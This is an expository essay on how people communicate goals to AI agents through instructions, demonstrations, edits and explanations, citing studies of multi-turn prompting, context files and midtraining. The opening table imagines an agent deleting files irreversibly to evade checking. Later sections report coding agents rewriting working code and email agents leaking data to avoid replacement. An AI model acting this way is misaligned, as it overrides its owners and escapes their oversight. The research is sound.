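| Goal | The reviewers need to find the final documents on Friday. | The agent keeps a copy in an obscure subfolder and deletes the one the reviewers have a link to. |
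| Preferences | Deleted files should stay in the bin for a while. | The agent removes them permanently, so nobody can check its choices. |
| Problem | Files are duplicates if their contents match, whatever their names. | The agent deletes one of two different budgets because they have the same name. |

The owner could write all this down, but the added instructions would also rely on assumptions. For example, "Keep the copy the reviewers will use" helps only if the agent knows which link the reviewers received. Even with a complete instruction, the owner would still need evidence that the agent had understood it, as *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* points out.

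### Working out what the speaker meant

People fill such gaps partly by considering what else the speaker could have said. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob infers that she didn't eat all of them, because then she would probably have said "all". The rational speech act model, which builds on Grice's work, turns this reasoning into a calculation. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps:

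L₀(w | u) ∝ 𝓛(u, w)

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · ln L₀(w | u))

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

The literal listener, L₀, uses only the conventional meanings of words. 𝓛(u, w) is 1 if utterance u fits meaning w and 0 if it doesn't. The speaker, S₁, prefers words that would lead a literal listener to the intended meaning, and a higher β makes this preference stronger. The pragmatic listener, L₁, infers which meaning probably led the speaker to choose those words. P(w) is how likely the listener thought meaning w was before hearing the utterance.

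Suppose the owner wants the agent to delete either the 60 duplicates alone or the duplicates and the 45 earlier drafts, and the agent assigns these equal probability. The owner can say "delete the duplicates" or "delete the duplicates and the drafts". The longer sentence fits only the second meaning, but the shorter one literally fits both, because an owner who wants both sets deleted also wants the duplicates deleted. A literal listener who hears the shorter sentence therefore gives each meaning a probability of 1/2.

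On the speaker's side, with β = 1, an owner who wants only the duplicates gone always uses the shorter sentence. An owner who wants the drafts gone too chooses between the shorter sentence, with a weight of 1/2, and the longer one, with a weight of 1, and so uses the shorter one a third of the time. When the agent hears "delete the duplicates", the two meanings have weights of 1 and 1/3, so the probability that the owner wants to keep the drafts is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. If the owner chooses words more carefully, with β = 3, this probability rises to 90%.

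The result depends on what the agent assumes about the owner. If the agent is initially 80% sure that people who ask for a clean-up want drafts gone too, the 75% falls to 43%, and the agent will lean towards deleting them. If the owner loosely calls drafts "duplicates", the shorter sentence is equally natural for both meanings, so it doesn't help the agent tell which one is intended. The same is true if the owner has forgotten that the drafts exist, because the owner then didn't choose to leave them out of the request. Sumers and colleagues also assume that both parties already agree on the literal meanings, so their model is better at explaining how people use common ground than how they acquire it.

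### Instructions and descriptions

Instead of telling the agent what to do, the owner can tell it how things are, for example that the drafts are the only record of who changed what. Sumers and colleagues separate instructions, which tell the listener which action to take, from descriptions, which tell the listener what makes actions good or bad. They compared the two in a game about picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and texture: green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A guide knows these values and can tell a tourist one thing, after which the tourist picks one mushroom from each of *H* patches. The guide can see only the first patch. The average value of what the guide says is

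U = (1/*H*) · U_present + (1 − 1/*H*) · U_future

where U_present is what the tourist earns in the first patch and U_future is the average for a later one. *H*, the horizon, stands for how long the listener will have to act alone.

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). Later patches hold any three of the nine kinds, and the tourist chooses at random when the guide's words don't determine which mushroom to pick.

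| What the guide says | First patch | Average later patch | Average over 1 patch | Over 2 | Over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

The instruction is best for a single patch because it picks out the best mushroom there. But only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the others the tourist has to guess. Knowing about green is useless in the first patch, which has nothing green, but about three-quarters of later patches contain something green. The warning about blue is a compromise, since it helps a little in the first patch and a fair amount in later ones.

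To test whether people choose their words this way, Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants play the guide for 28 tourists each, picking an instruction or a description from menus. Participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit one patch, and mostly gave descriptions when the tourist would visit two or four. Ninety-six of them used both kinds.

The researchers then gave these 2,772 messages to several simulated listeners. A listener that took them literally would have earned an average of 0.79 out of a possible 1.75 in later patches, while a pragmatic listener, which inferred both the values and how far ahead the guide was thinking, would have earned 0.94. The pragmatic listener treats an instruction as a sign that the guide is thinking only about the current patch, so it generalises from it cautiously. Participants also tended to choose true descriptions over exaggerated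 ones that would have earned more, so a listener could safely infer even more from what they said.

Real instructions are messier than this. The guides knew the exact values, chose from a short menu and couldn't be misheard, and the listeners were equations instead of language models. But the basic argument doesn't depend on mushrooms. For a single clean-up before Friday, the owner can simply point to the 60 files. If the agent will look after the folder all year, the sentence about the drafts is more useful because it also covers drafts that nobody has written yet. (It is also a reason, and reasons have effects of their own, including in the training of models.)

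### When the specification arrives in pieces

People seldom put everything they want into one message. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examined two samples of real conversations with AI systems and found that in about half of them, part of the request appeared only in messages before the last one. Spreading a request across messages works only if the system can combine them.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well language models follow instructions given over several messages. They split about 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, into "shards" that together contained the same information. In one school maths problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long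 he will need to get ready for the snowball fight. The numbers follow one message at a time, and the melting may come last. A model that answers before it is given the melting rate will answer three hours instead of the correct five.

A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers ran over 200,000 conversations with 15 models, repeating each instruction ten times. On average, the models' scores were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording wasn't the cause. The scoring favoured the split version, since a model could answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt.

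Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues measured a model's aptitude by its 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of the same instruction, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A person could therefore give the model the same pieces of information twice and get one good answer and one bad one.

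The models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and kept using those assumptions when new information arrived. Two reasoning models did no better than the rest, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions. Warning the models that requests might be incomplete raised scores by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message helped more. Laban and colleagues report that, on four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65, and a single summary at the end raised it to 77. GPT-4o scored 93 when it received the complete instruction all at once.

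Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead blame a misunderstanding between user and model. They split success into inferring what the user wants and doing it. Even a model that succeeds at 95% of the tasks it understands will succeed in only about 57% of conversations if it understands 60% of them. When a request is incomplete, the model fills in what an average user would want. It may then treat the user's next message as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. Liu and colleagues add a second model that rewrites the conversation as one explicit instruction, guided by lessons from earlier failures, and report that this recovers much of the lost performance.

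They go too far, though, in arguing that larger models and better training can't close the gap because the necessary information is missing. By the last message, the conversation contains every piece, and models do well when they get the same pieces in a list. The simulated user gives no clear sign that the earlier answers were wrong, whereas a real person who read "three hours" might well reply "no, they melt". But real people also change their minds, which Laban suspects would make the losses worse.

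Training also seems to help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) gave small models a request in pieces and had them learn from copies of themselves that saw the whole request at once. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

Newer models have improved less than one might expect. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The labs have since released much stronger models.

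The size of the loss also depends on the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 multi-step factual questions across several messages and tested ten models, some of them more recent than Laban's. Scores fell by 17% when the models answered from memory, by 12% when the system searched a document collection using everything the user had said so far, and by 16% when it searched using only the latest message. Part of the failure can therefore come from the software around the model, which may look up a fragment such as "it was that person's second film" without the sentence that identifies the person.

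All these tests concern answers, which a model can revise, but an agent may act between messages. If the owner writes "tidy the folder", then "it's for the reviewers", and only then "keep the drafts", the agent may already have deleted the drafts. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to have the model combine all their requests into one instruction, then start again with it. Users working with an agent would do better to combine their requests before the work begins.

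### Standing instructions

Programmers who use coding agents often keep lasting instructions in a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a project's code folder. The agent reads it at the start of every session. The file typically describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Over 60,000 public projects have one, and the companies that make the agents recommend them.

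*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Four coding agents tried 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a context file. They tried each task without a file, with the developers' file and with an AI-generated one. They also tried 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no context file, with and without a generated one. Generated files lowered the success rate by 2 points on the first set of tasks and 0.5 points on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Chance could easily explain any of these differences. But the files raised the cost of running the agents, by over 20% on average for the generated ones.

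The agents did follow the files. They used a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests, read more files and did more reasoning, which explains the cost. But overviews of the project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. Descriptions were best for later tasks in the mushroom game, probably because the tourist had no other way to learn the values, whereas an agent can look through a project to see how it is organised. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend including only what the agent couldn't find in the project's existing documentation, such as unusual conventions.

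The evaluation may also have missed some of the benefit. The researchers had rewritten each task as a detailed specification, which left less for a context file to add, and they counted a task as a success if the code passed its tests. A file that helped an agent understand and follow the team's preferred coding style would not have changed the score.

Lindley and colleagues take the result as a sign that writing context down is necessary but not sufficient, because the reasoning behind it often stays unwritten. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. In attempts that nearly succeeded, the agents had mostly made design or programming mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Code succeeded 53% of the time without any context and 56% with the full file, while OpenAI's Codex succeeded 59% of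 the time without context and 57% with the file. But with so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

Some evidence does favor AGENTS.md files. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex make 124 small changes in 10 projects. With the file, its median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and its median output fell by 17%. The researchers didn't measure whether the changes were correct, and they had selected projects whose files covered both structure and conventions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) mentions another evaluation in which such files improved success.

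Khatri suggests that the studies disagree partly because a file can matter only on tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and those tasks differ between agents. The contents of the file probably matter too. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes, which an agent could otherwise have learned only by waiting. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, although this result comes from only five tasks.

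A standing instruction can also become outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the context file called for one convention while all the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its convention without updating the file. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

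Xu and Wu trace this to the way the information reaches the model. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as an instruction but began as a description of the code. The agent's software passes that line to the model as an instruction, while the code itself arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, the model can give an outdated description more weight than the current code.

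The researchers then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, in which they told the agents to follow the existing code where it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. The agents now followed the code in 91% of their choices, up from 4%, and no longer rewrote working code. This instruction suits projects whose documentation is out of date, the only kind in the study. If a team has just adopted a new convention and documented it before changing the code, the same instruction will make the agents continue the old one. Agents can't tell from the documentation and the code which of the two is current, unless somebody has told them.

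The request to report conflicts is useful in either case. Both agents reported the conflict in all 160 runs with the added sentence, whereas Codex had mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs without that sentence. The owner of the project folder could add a similar line to a standing rule such as "archive anything older than a year". If the agent then reports that the rule would archive a spreadsheet the grant report cites, the owner can correct the rule before the agent applies it again.

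## Demonstration: showing the system what to do

The owner of the project folder could tidy one subfolder and let the agent carry on in the same way, instead of writing a rule about old drafts. Suppose the owner moves an old budget draft into a subfolder called "history". The agent has to work out why before it can deal with the other 44 drafts. The owner may want a record of who changed what, or may only want the draft out of sight.

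Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores outcomes, and learns how to behave. In the inverse problem, the program starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function.

### Behaviour as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a person's behaviour as a choice among options, many of which the person never mentions. The better the outcome of an option, the more likely the person is to choose it:

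P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Here c* is what the person did, and C is the choice set, everything the person could have done. The sum runs over every option c in C. The grounding function, ψ, turns each option into the behaviour or outcome it leads to, so that the reward function r can score it. ("Grounding" here does not refer to checking that somebody has understood.) β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option. At β = 1, an option with one more point of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

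Suppose the agent considers two reward functions for the owner, with β = 1.

| What the owner can do with the draft | Reward if the owner wants a record | Probability | Reward if the owner only wants tidiness | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move it to "history" | 2 | 67% | 1 | 24% |
| Leave it where it is | 1 | 24% | 0 | 9% |
| Delete it | 0 | 9% | 2 | 67% |

If the agent starts out undecided and sees the owner move the draft, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.67/(0.67 + 0.24), or about 73%, that the owner wants a record. Seeing the owner move a second draft the same way raises this to 88%. With β = 3, a single draft would raise it to 95%. An agent that overestimates β will therefore draw strong conclusions from an accidental move.

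The choice set matters just as much. Suppose the owner's account has no permission to delete files. The owner can then only move the draft or leave it, and moving it has a probability of 73% under both reward functions. Seeing the move should therefore leave the agent's belief at 50%. If the agent wrongly assumes that the owner could have deleted the draft, its belief will rise to 73% without any evidence. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, noting that nobody could list every option in a demonstration, so the system has to guess what the options were.

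Comparisons fit the same formula. The agent could show the owner two versions of the subfolder, one with the draft in "history" and one without the draft, and ask which is better. C then contains only these two versions, and ψ leaves them as they are. If the owner picks the version with the draft, the probability that the owner wants a record rises from 50% to 77%. The agent has to choose the pair carefully. Asking whether to move the draft or leave it would waste the owner's time, because both reward functions predict the same answer.

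In a correction, the person changes something the system has already begun to do. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, C contains all the pushes they could have given. ψ turns each push into a whole path by bending the robot's planned route smoothly through the new point, keeping its start and end fixed. A software agent also needs a way to turn a correction into a whole outcome. If the owner takes one draft back out of the bin, the agent has to decide whether this means a folder with only that draft restored or one with all 45 restored.

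Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to several other kinds of behaviour. A person who switches a robot off has chosen that over leaving it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. An untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people avoid the carpet. By the same reasoning, drafts that have survived several earlier clean-ups are probably there on purpose. For instructions, the options are the sentences the person could have said, and the formula becomes the rational speech act model.

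Because one formula covers all the kinds of evidence, the agent can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. One moved draft and one answered comparison together bring the probability that the owner wants a record to 90%. This assumes that the two are independent given the reward, which may be false if the owner answers the comparison to be consistent. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

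### One action, several reasons

Suppose a teacher in a game collects a pink circle and ignores a white square. The teacher may value pink things, circles, or only things that are both. If the wanted object is worth 1 and the other 0, the teacher has a 73% chance of making this choice under all three explanations, so a learner who considered them equally likely beforehand still does. Seeing the same choice again wouldn't help the learner distinguish between them.

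If the teacher instead takes a white circle next and ignores a pink triangle, the probability that shape alone matters rises to 49%, while the probability for colour alone falls to 18% and the probability for the combination stays at 33%. So the learner needs contrasting examples more than repeated ones. It also needs to be able to see colour and shape, because no demonstration can point to a feature it can't detect. The owner's "history" subfolder is ambiguous in the same way, since a draft might belong there because it is old, because it is a draft or because it is about the budget. Example answers used to train language models can be ambiguous too, which is one reason to add explanations to them.

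### Showing and doing

People can make their actions easier to interpret if they know somebody is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is teaching a beginner may make a point of washing their hands where the beginner can see.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Ho and colleagues model a demonstrator who also thinks about what an observer would conclude:

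P_show(d | r) = P_obs(r | d)^α / Σ P_obs(r | d′)^α

P_obs(r | d) is the probability that an observer who sees demonstration d would assign to the true reward function r. The sum covers all the demonstrations d′ that the teacher could give. A higher α means the teacher more reliably picks the most informative demonstration.

Suppose the owner wants to show the agent that it should keep cited files, and has two subfolders to choose from. In one, the cited files are also the newest, so an observer would be only 50% sure that citation was the reason for keeping them. In the other, the cited files are old, and the observer would be 95% sure. Someone who just wants a tidy folder has no reason to prefer either. With α = 1, an owner who is teaching picks the more informative subfolder 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50) = 66% of the time, and with α = 4, 93% of the time.

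Ho and colleagues tested the model on people who moved through a grid of squares. In one experiment, the two goals were at the upper right and lower right. Someone who goes right and then up seems to be heading for the lower goal for most of the way, whereas going up first avoids the confusion. Participants who had to show a partner where the reward was took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

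A second experiment used coloured squares, some of which lost participants points. Participants who were showing the task crossed more of the safe colours than those who were simply doing it, and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those doing the task. The extra moves were pointless for navigation but made clear which colours were safe. A standard learning algorithm still recovered the point values better from the participants who were showing, even though it treated everyone as simply doing the task.

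Human observers benefit as well. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) gave people 464 recorded demonstrations and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by about another 14%.

The extra gain is small, but it depends on common ground, because the observer has to know that the demonstrator meant to be informative. An agent that mistakes a log of its owner's ordinary work for a lesson may find meaning in the owner opening the same file twice, when the owner did so only because a phone call interrupted the work.

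### Show or tell?

Whether an owner should demonstrate or explain in words seems to depend on what both parties can see. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested this with 164 pairs of people recruited online. One person in each pair, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles added points, squares subtracted them, and triangles were worth zero. Colour determined how many points a circle or square added or subtracted. The learner could see the shapes and colours but had to work out the values.

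After each of the ten rounds, the other person taught the learner, either by typing messages or by playing the same round while the learner watched. All the teachers could see how many points each object was worth. In half of the conditions, they could also see the learner's screen, with its colours and shapes. The table gives the learners' mean final scores.

| How the teacher taught | Teacher also saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only the points |
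|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

For comparison, two other groups played alone. Those who could see the point values averaged 168, and those who saw only colours and shapes averaged 59.

Chat worked fairly well when the teacher could see what the learner saw. Learners averaged 100 points, having picked up much of the rule, though they remained far below 168. Demonstration worked about as well, with an average of 98. When teachers could no longer see the colours and shapes, the average for chat fell to 59, exactly the same as for people with no teacher, while the average for demonstration was 105. That seven-point increase is well within chance, so hiding the features probably didn't help demonstrators, but it did them no visible harm.

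The messages explain the collapse. Teachers who saw the learner's screen wrote things like "pink is high positive", which applies in every round. Teachers who didn't see it had to refer to positions and past moves, as in "top left corner is the best", which stopped applying in the next round because the objects had changed. Demonstrators didn't need words, because they collected the valuable objects and the learner could see that these were circles.

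But only learners who had chatted with a teacher who saw their screen valued pink circles, the objects worth the most, as highly as they should have. Learners who had watched demonstrations came to prefer circles in general but missed the differences between colours.

All the participants were human, so the scores don't measure how well any AI system learns. Messages also went only from teacher to learner. If learners could have replied, asking about colour wouldn't have helped much when the teacher couldn't see it, but they might have described the objects to the teacher. The experiment hid features only from teachers, so while demonstration makes up for a teacher who doesn't know how the learner sees the task, it may not help a learner who can't see what matters.

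This result is still useful to people who work with agents, because they often don't know how an agent encodes a task. The problem is milder for the project folder, since the owner and a current language model both know what "cited in the grant report" means. It is probably worse for matters of taste, where the owner may recognise a good layout without being able to describe it.

### Harder rules

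Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied how complicated the rule was in a later study, also titled *Show or tell?*. Among 208 pairs, language conveyed the rule better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew as the rule became more complicated. A teacher could type "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", whereas a learner watching a demonstration had to discover the pattern and often settled on a simpler one. A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the features from some teachers. This made teaching by language much less effective but left demonstration largely unaffected.

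When the rule was moderately complicated, demonstrators rated the game as easy, but their learners rated it as hard. In the language conditions, teachers' and learners' ratings were roughly the same. An agent may therefore have trouble learning from a clean-up demonstration that its owner found effortless to give.

Unlike the people in the grid experiments, who went out of their way to be informative, most demonstrators in this study simply played well. Of their demonstrations, 75% earned the most points available in the round. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a demonstrator will try to be informative. Eight seconds may have left these demonstrators too little time for detours, or they may have thought good play was informative enough.

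Language may teach hard rules better than demonstration does only because people already share so many words. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) examined this in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, with pairs of small neural networks that began with no common language. One network learned to teach the other which coloured shapes were valuable, using either ten invented symbols or two demonstrations.

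In situations the networks hadn't trained on, demonstration worked better with three colours and three shapes, but the invented language worked better with four or more of each. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of facts to convey. Each demonstration was a choice among three objects, so going from three colours and three shapes to six of each raises the number of possible demonstrations from 84 to 7,140, but the number of facts, such as "red is good", only from 6 to 12. The networks had 128,000 training games in which to develop their code, so the result doesn't mean that strangers can do without shared conventions. It also depends partly on how many symbols and demonstrations the researchers allowed.

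A demonstration and an instruction can also each supply information the other lacks. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm delivers a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. A person who demonstrates a curved path may want the mug near them, away from the laptop, or both. The instruction "Stay away" leaves out what to stay away from. But a language model given the demonstration, the instruction and the shortest path for comparison can often work out that the person means the laptop.

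The language model then marks which of 19 measurements, such as the laptop's position, matter for the instruction. During training, the method penalises the learned reward function if it changes when an irrelevant measurement changes. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations, using up to 4.7 times less data. In the folder example, the owner could likewise move one draft and add "because of the auditors".

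### Learning from examples and edits

People who work with language models constantly demonstrate what they want, by writing examples or rewriting the model's output. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on fewer than ten examples from one person. The method assumes that the person's version is better than anything the model would have written. If the person supplies five emails, comparing each with ten attempts by the model gives 50 comparisons, and the model can write more attempts during training. In terms of reward-rational choice, the model's attempts stand in for the options the person rejected.

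In a study with 16 people who edited emails, the trained model's win rate was 28 percentage points higher than that of a model prompted with the same people's descriptions of what they wanted. It was also 24 points higher than that of a model given the examples in its prompt. This fits the idea that people can show a style more easily than they can describe it. But the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may make better use of a description. The method also assumes that the person writes better emails than the model does. If that is false, training will teach the model the person's faults.

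An edit is harder to interpret than an example written from scratch, because nobody knows why the person stopped editing. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that a single edit can be read in three ways: the edited text is an example to imitate, the edited text is preferred to the original, or the amount of editing is a quantity the model should reduce.

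The researchers tested the first two readings with simulated users, who had several preferences about how a summary should look. Some users fixed everything they disliked, while others fixed only part of it each time. The table shows how much a user who fixed everything still had to edit the trained models' summaries, relative to the summaries' length.

| How the model learned from the edits | Trained on complete edits | Trained on partial edits |
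|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preferring the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Imitation worked when the edits were complete but barely helped when they were partial, since the model then copied texts that still had faults. Partial edits did less harm to learning from comparisons, because a partly corrected summary is still better than the original. Combining the two methods was by far the best for summaries, but for emails, comparisons alone did as well or better. Misra and colleagues therefore tried keeping several trained models and shifting towards the one whose output users edited least. This gave the smallest worst-case loss across the four settings.

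Real users are likely to be a mixture. Someone in a hurry applies a low grounding criterion and leaves a clumsy sentence alone, so unchanged text is weak evidence that the owner approves of it, much like a brief "yes" in conversation.

Edits can also contain knowledge that the system never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' changes to medical notes that an AI system had drafted from recorded consultations. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the system's input doesn't support. A doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the consultation. A model trained to imitate such edits learns to write down laboratory results it hasn't seen.

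Real edits of this kind are confidential, so as a substitute the researchers had a language model edit drafts of hospital summaries to match what clinicians had written. Training on all the edits made three small models' summaries more like the clinicians', but also less faithful to the patients' records. Nurse practitioners reviewed ten cases, and in eight of them the untrained model's summary was better supported by the records than the trained model's. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the trained model's summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine of the ten cases, and most of the improvement in content remained.

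The filter was another language model. When it judged whether the records supported an edit, it agreed with clinicians on about 78% of the edits. Agreement fell to 52% when it had to tell personal habits from generally useful changes, but the clinicians often disagreed about that among themselves. Filtering keeps the false lesson out of the training data, but it also throws away a sign of what the system was missing. If doctors keep adding laboratory results, the better remedy is probably to give the system access to them.

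### Learning from recorded work

Some recent assistants learn from people who aren't trying to teach them. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that transcribes screenshots of a person's work and tries to infer the motives behind it. *Deep Personalization* (2026) condenses what a desktop assistant has observed about one user into a short account of the user's goals and when they want help. Its language model is instructed not to treat an application or task as a preference just because it recurs.

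That warning is sensible because habits have many causes. An owner who renames files by hand every Friday may like to check each one, or may not know that a program could do it. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) addresses the second possibility with a system that reconstructs people's actions from screen recordings and suggests more efficient ways of working. So from the same recording, one assistant might learn to leave the renaming to the owner, while another might offer to automate it.

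In the formula for reward-rational choice, the disagreement is about C, since automation was an option only if the owner knew about it. More recordings of the same Friday routine can't settle this, but the assistant could settle it by renaming one batch automatically, showing the owner the result beside the usual one, and asking which way to do it next week.

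## Explanation: giving reasons, in both directions

Suppose the owner of the project folder has told the agent to keep the drafts, and the agent then finds two files the owner never mentioned. One is an exported comment thread in which two colleagues argue about the travel budget, and the other is an early draft of a party invitation. The instruction covers the invitation but not the thread. An agent that has watched the owner move a budget draft into "history" may do no better, because neither file looks much like a budget draft. But if the owner has explained that the auditors may ask who changed what, the agent can work out that the thread matters and the invitation doesn't.

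An agent that knows the reason for a rule can apply the rule to new cases by checking each new file against its purpose. It can also recognise when the rule stops applying, for example once the audit is over. But the owner then depends more on the agent's judgement. An agent that wrongly believes auditors only read spreadsheets will delete the comment thread, and one that decides too early that the audit is over will delete the rest of the files.

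Companies that train language models face the same choice. Anthropic's constitution, which states how its Claude models should act, used to be a list of standalone principles. The January 2026 version mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic hopes that a model given the reasons will behave well in situations that no rule covers.

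### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Developers usually teach a model how to behave by training it on example conversations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before this one. After the model has learned language from a large body of general text, it trains on invented documents that discuss its behaviour specification and the reasons behind it.

The researchers first tested this with cheese preferences. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained certain preferences by the value of cheap, accessible things, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant said, for example, that it preferred cream cheese to Brie. When the researchers asked about art, transport and fashion, the first copy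 tended to prefer the more affordable items. The second more often took pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had less effect on models that were not trained on the cheese conversations.

The examples alone couldn't have produced this difference because they fit both explanations equally well, like the pink circle that a teacher might value for its colour or its shape. The documents made one explanation more likely from the start.

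The cheese result has turned out to be less dependable than it first looked. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the published materials allowed, on six models. They pointed out that documents praising America may simply make a model more pro-American, whatever it later learns about cheese. To show that the documents change what a model learns from the examples, the examples have to move a model that has read the documents further than one that hasn't:

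[T(documents, examples) − T(documents, no examples)] − [T(no documents, examples) − T(no documents, no examples)] > 0

Here T is how often the model expresses the value. Suppose the cheese examples raise T from 60% to 75% in a model that has read the documents, and from 40% to 45% in one that hasn't. The difference between the two gains is 15 − 5 = 10 points, so the documents changed what the examples taught. Baines and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, covering two values in each of six models. The difference was clearly positive in six, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The largest was about 20 points. The effect seems to be real in some models, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

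### Reasons and misbehaviour

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent learns from the emails that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The documents explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why "the ends justify the means" is a poor guide for a system that knows so little about its situation. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were simple exchanges with a user, without tools or emails.

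| Model | Before this training | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The percentages measure how often the models took a harmful action. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the result of combining them. Baines and colleagues got similar figures when they ran the same tests on the published models, and again when they trained their own, so this result is better supported than the one about cheese.

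On Qwen3, though, the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. When the examples included written reasoning and the researchers used up to 80,000 of them, training on examples alone caught up, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. A harder test might still show a difference between them, but on the evidence so far, the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed. Without the documents, Qwen3 needed about ten times as many examples with reasoning to do as well.

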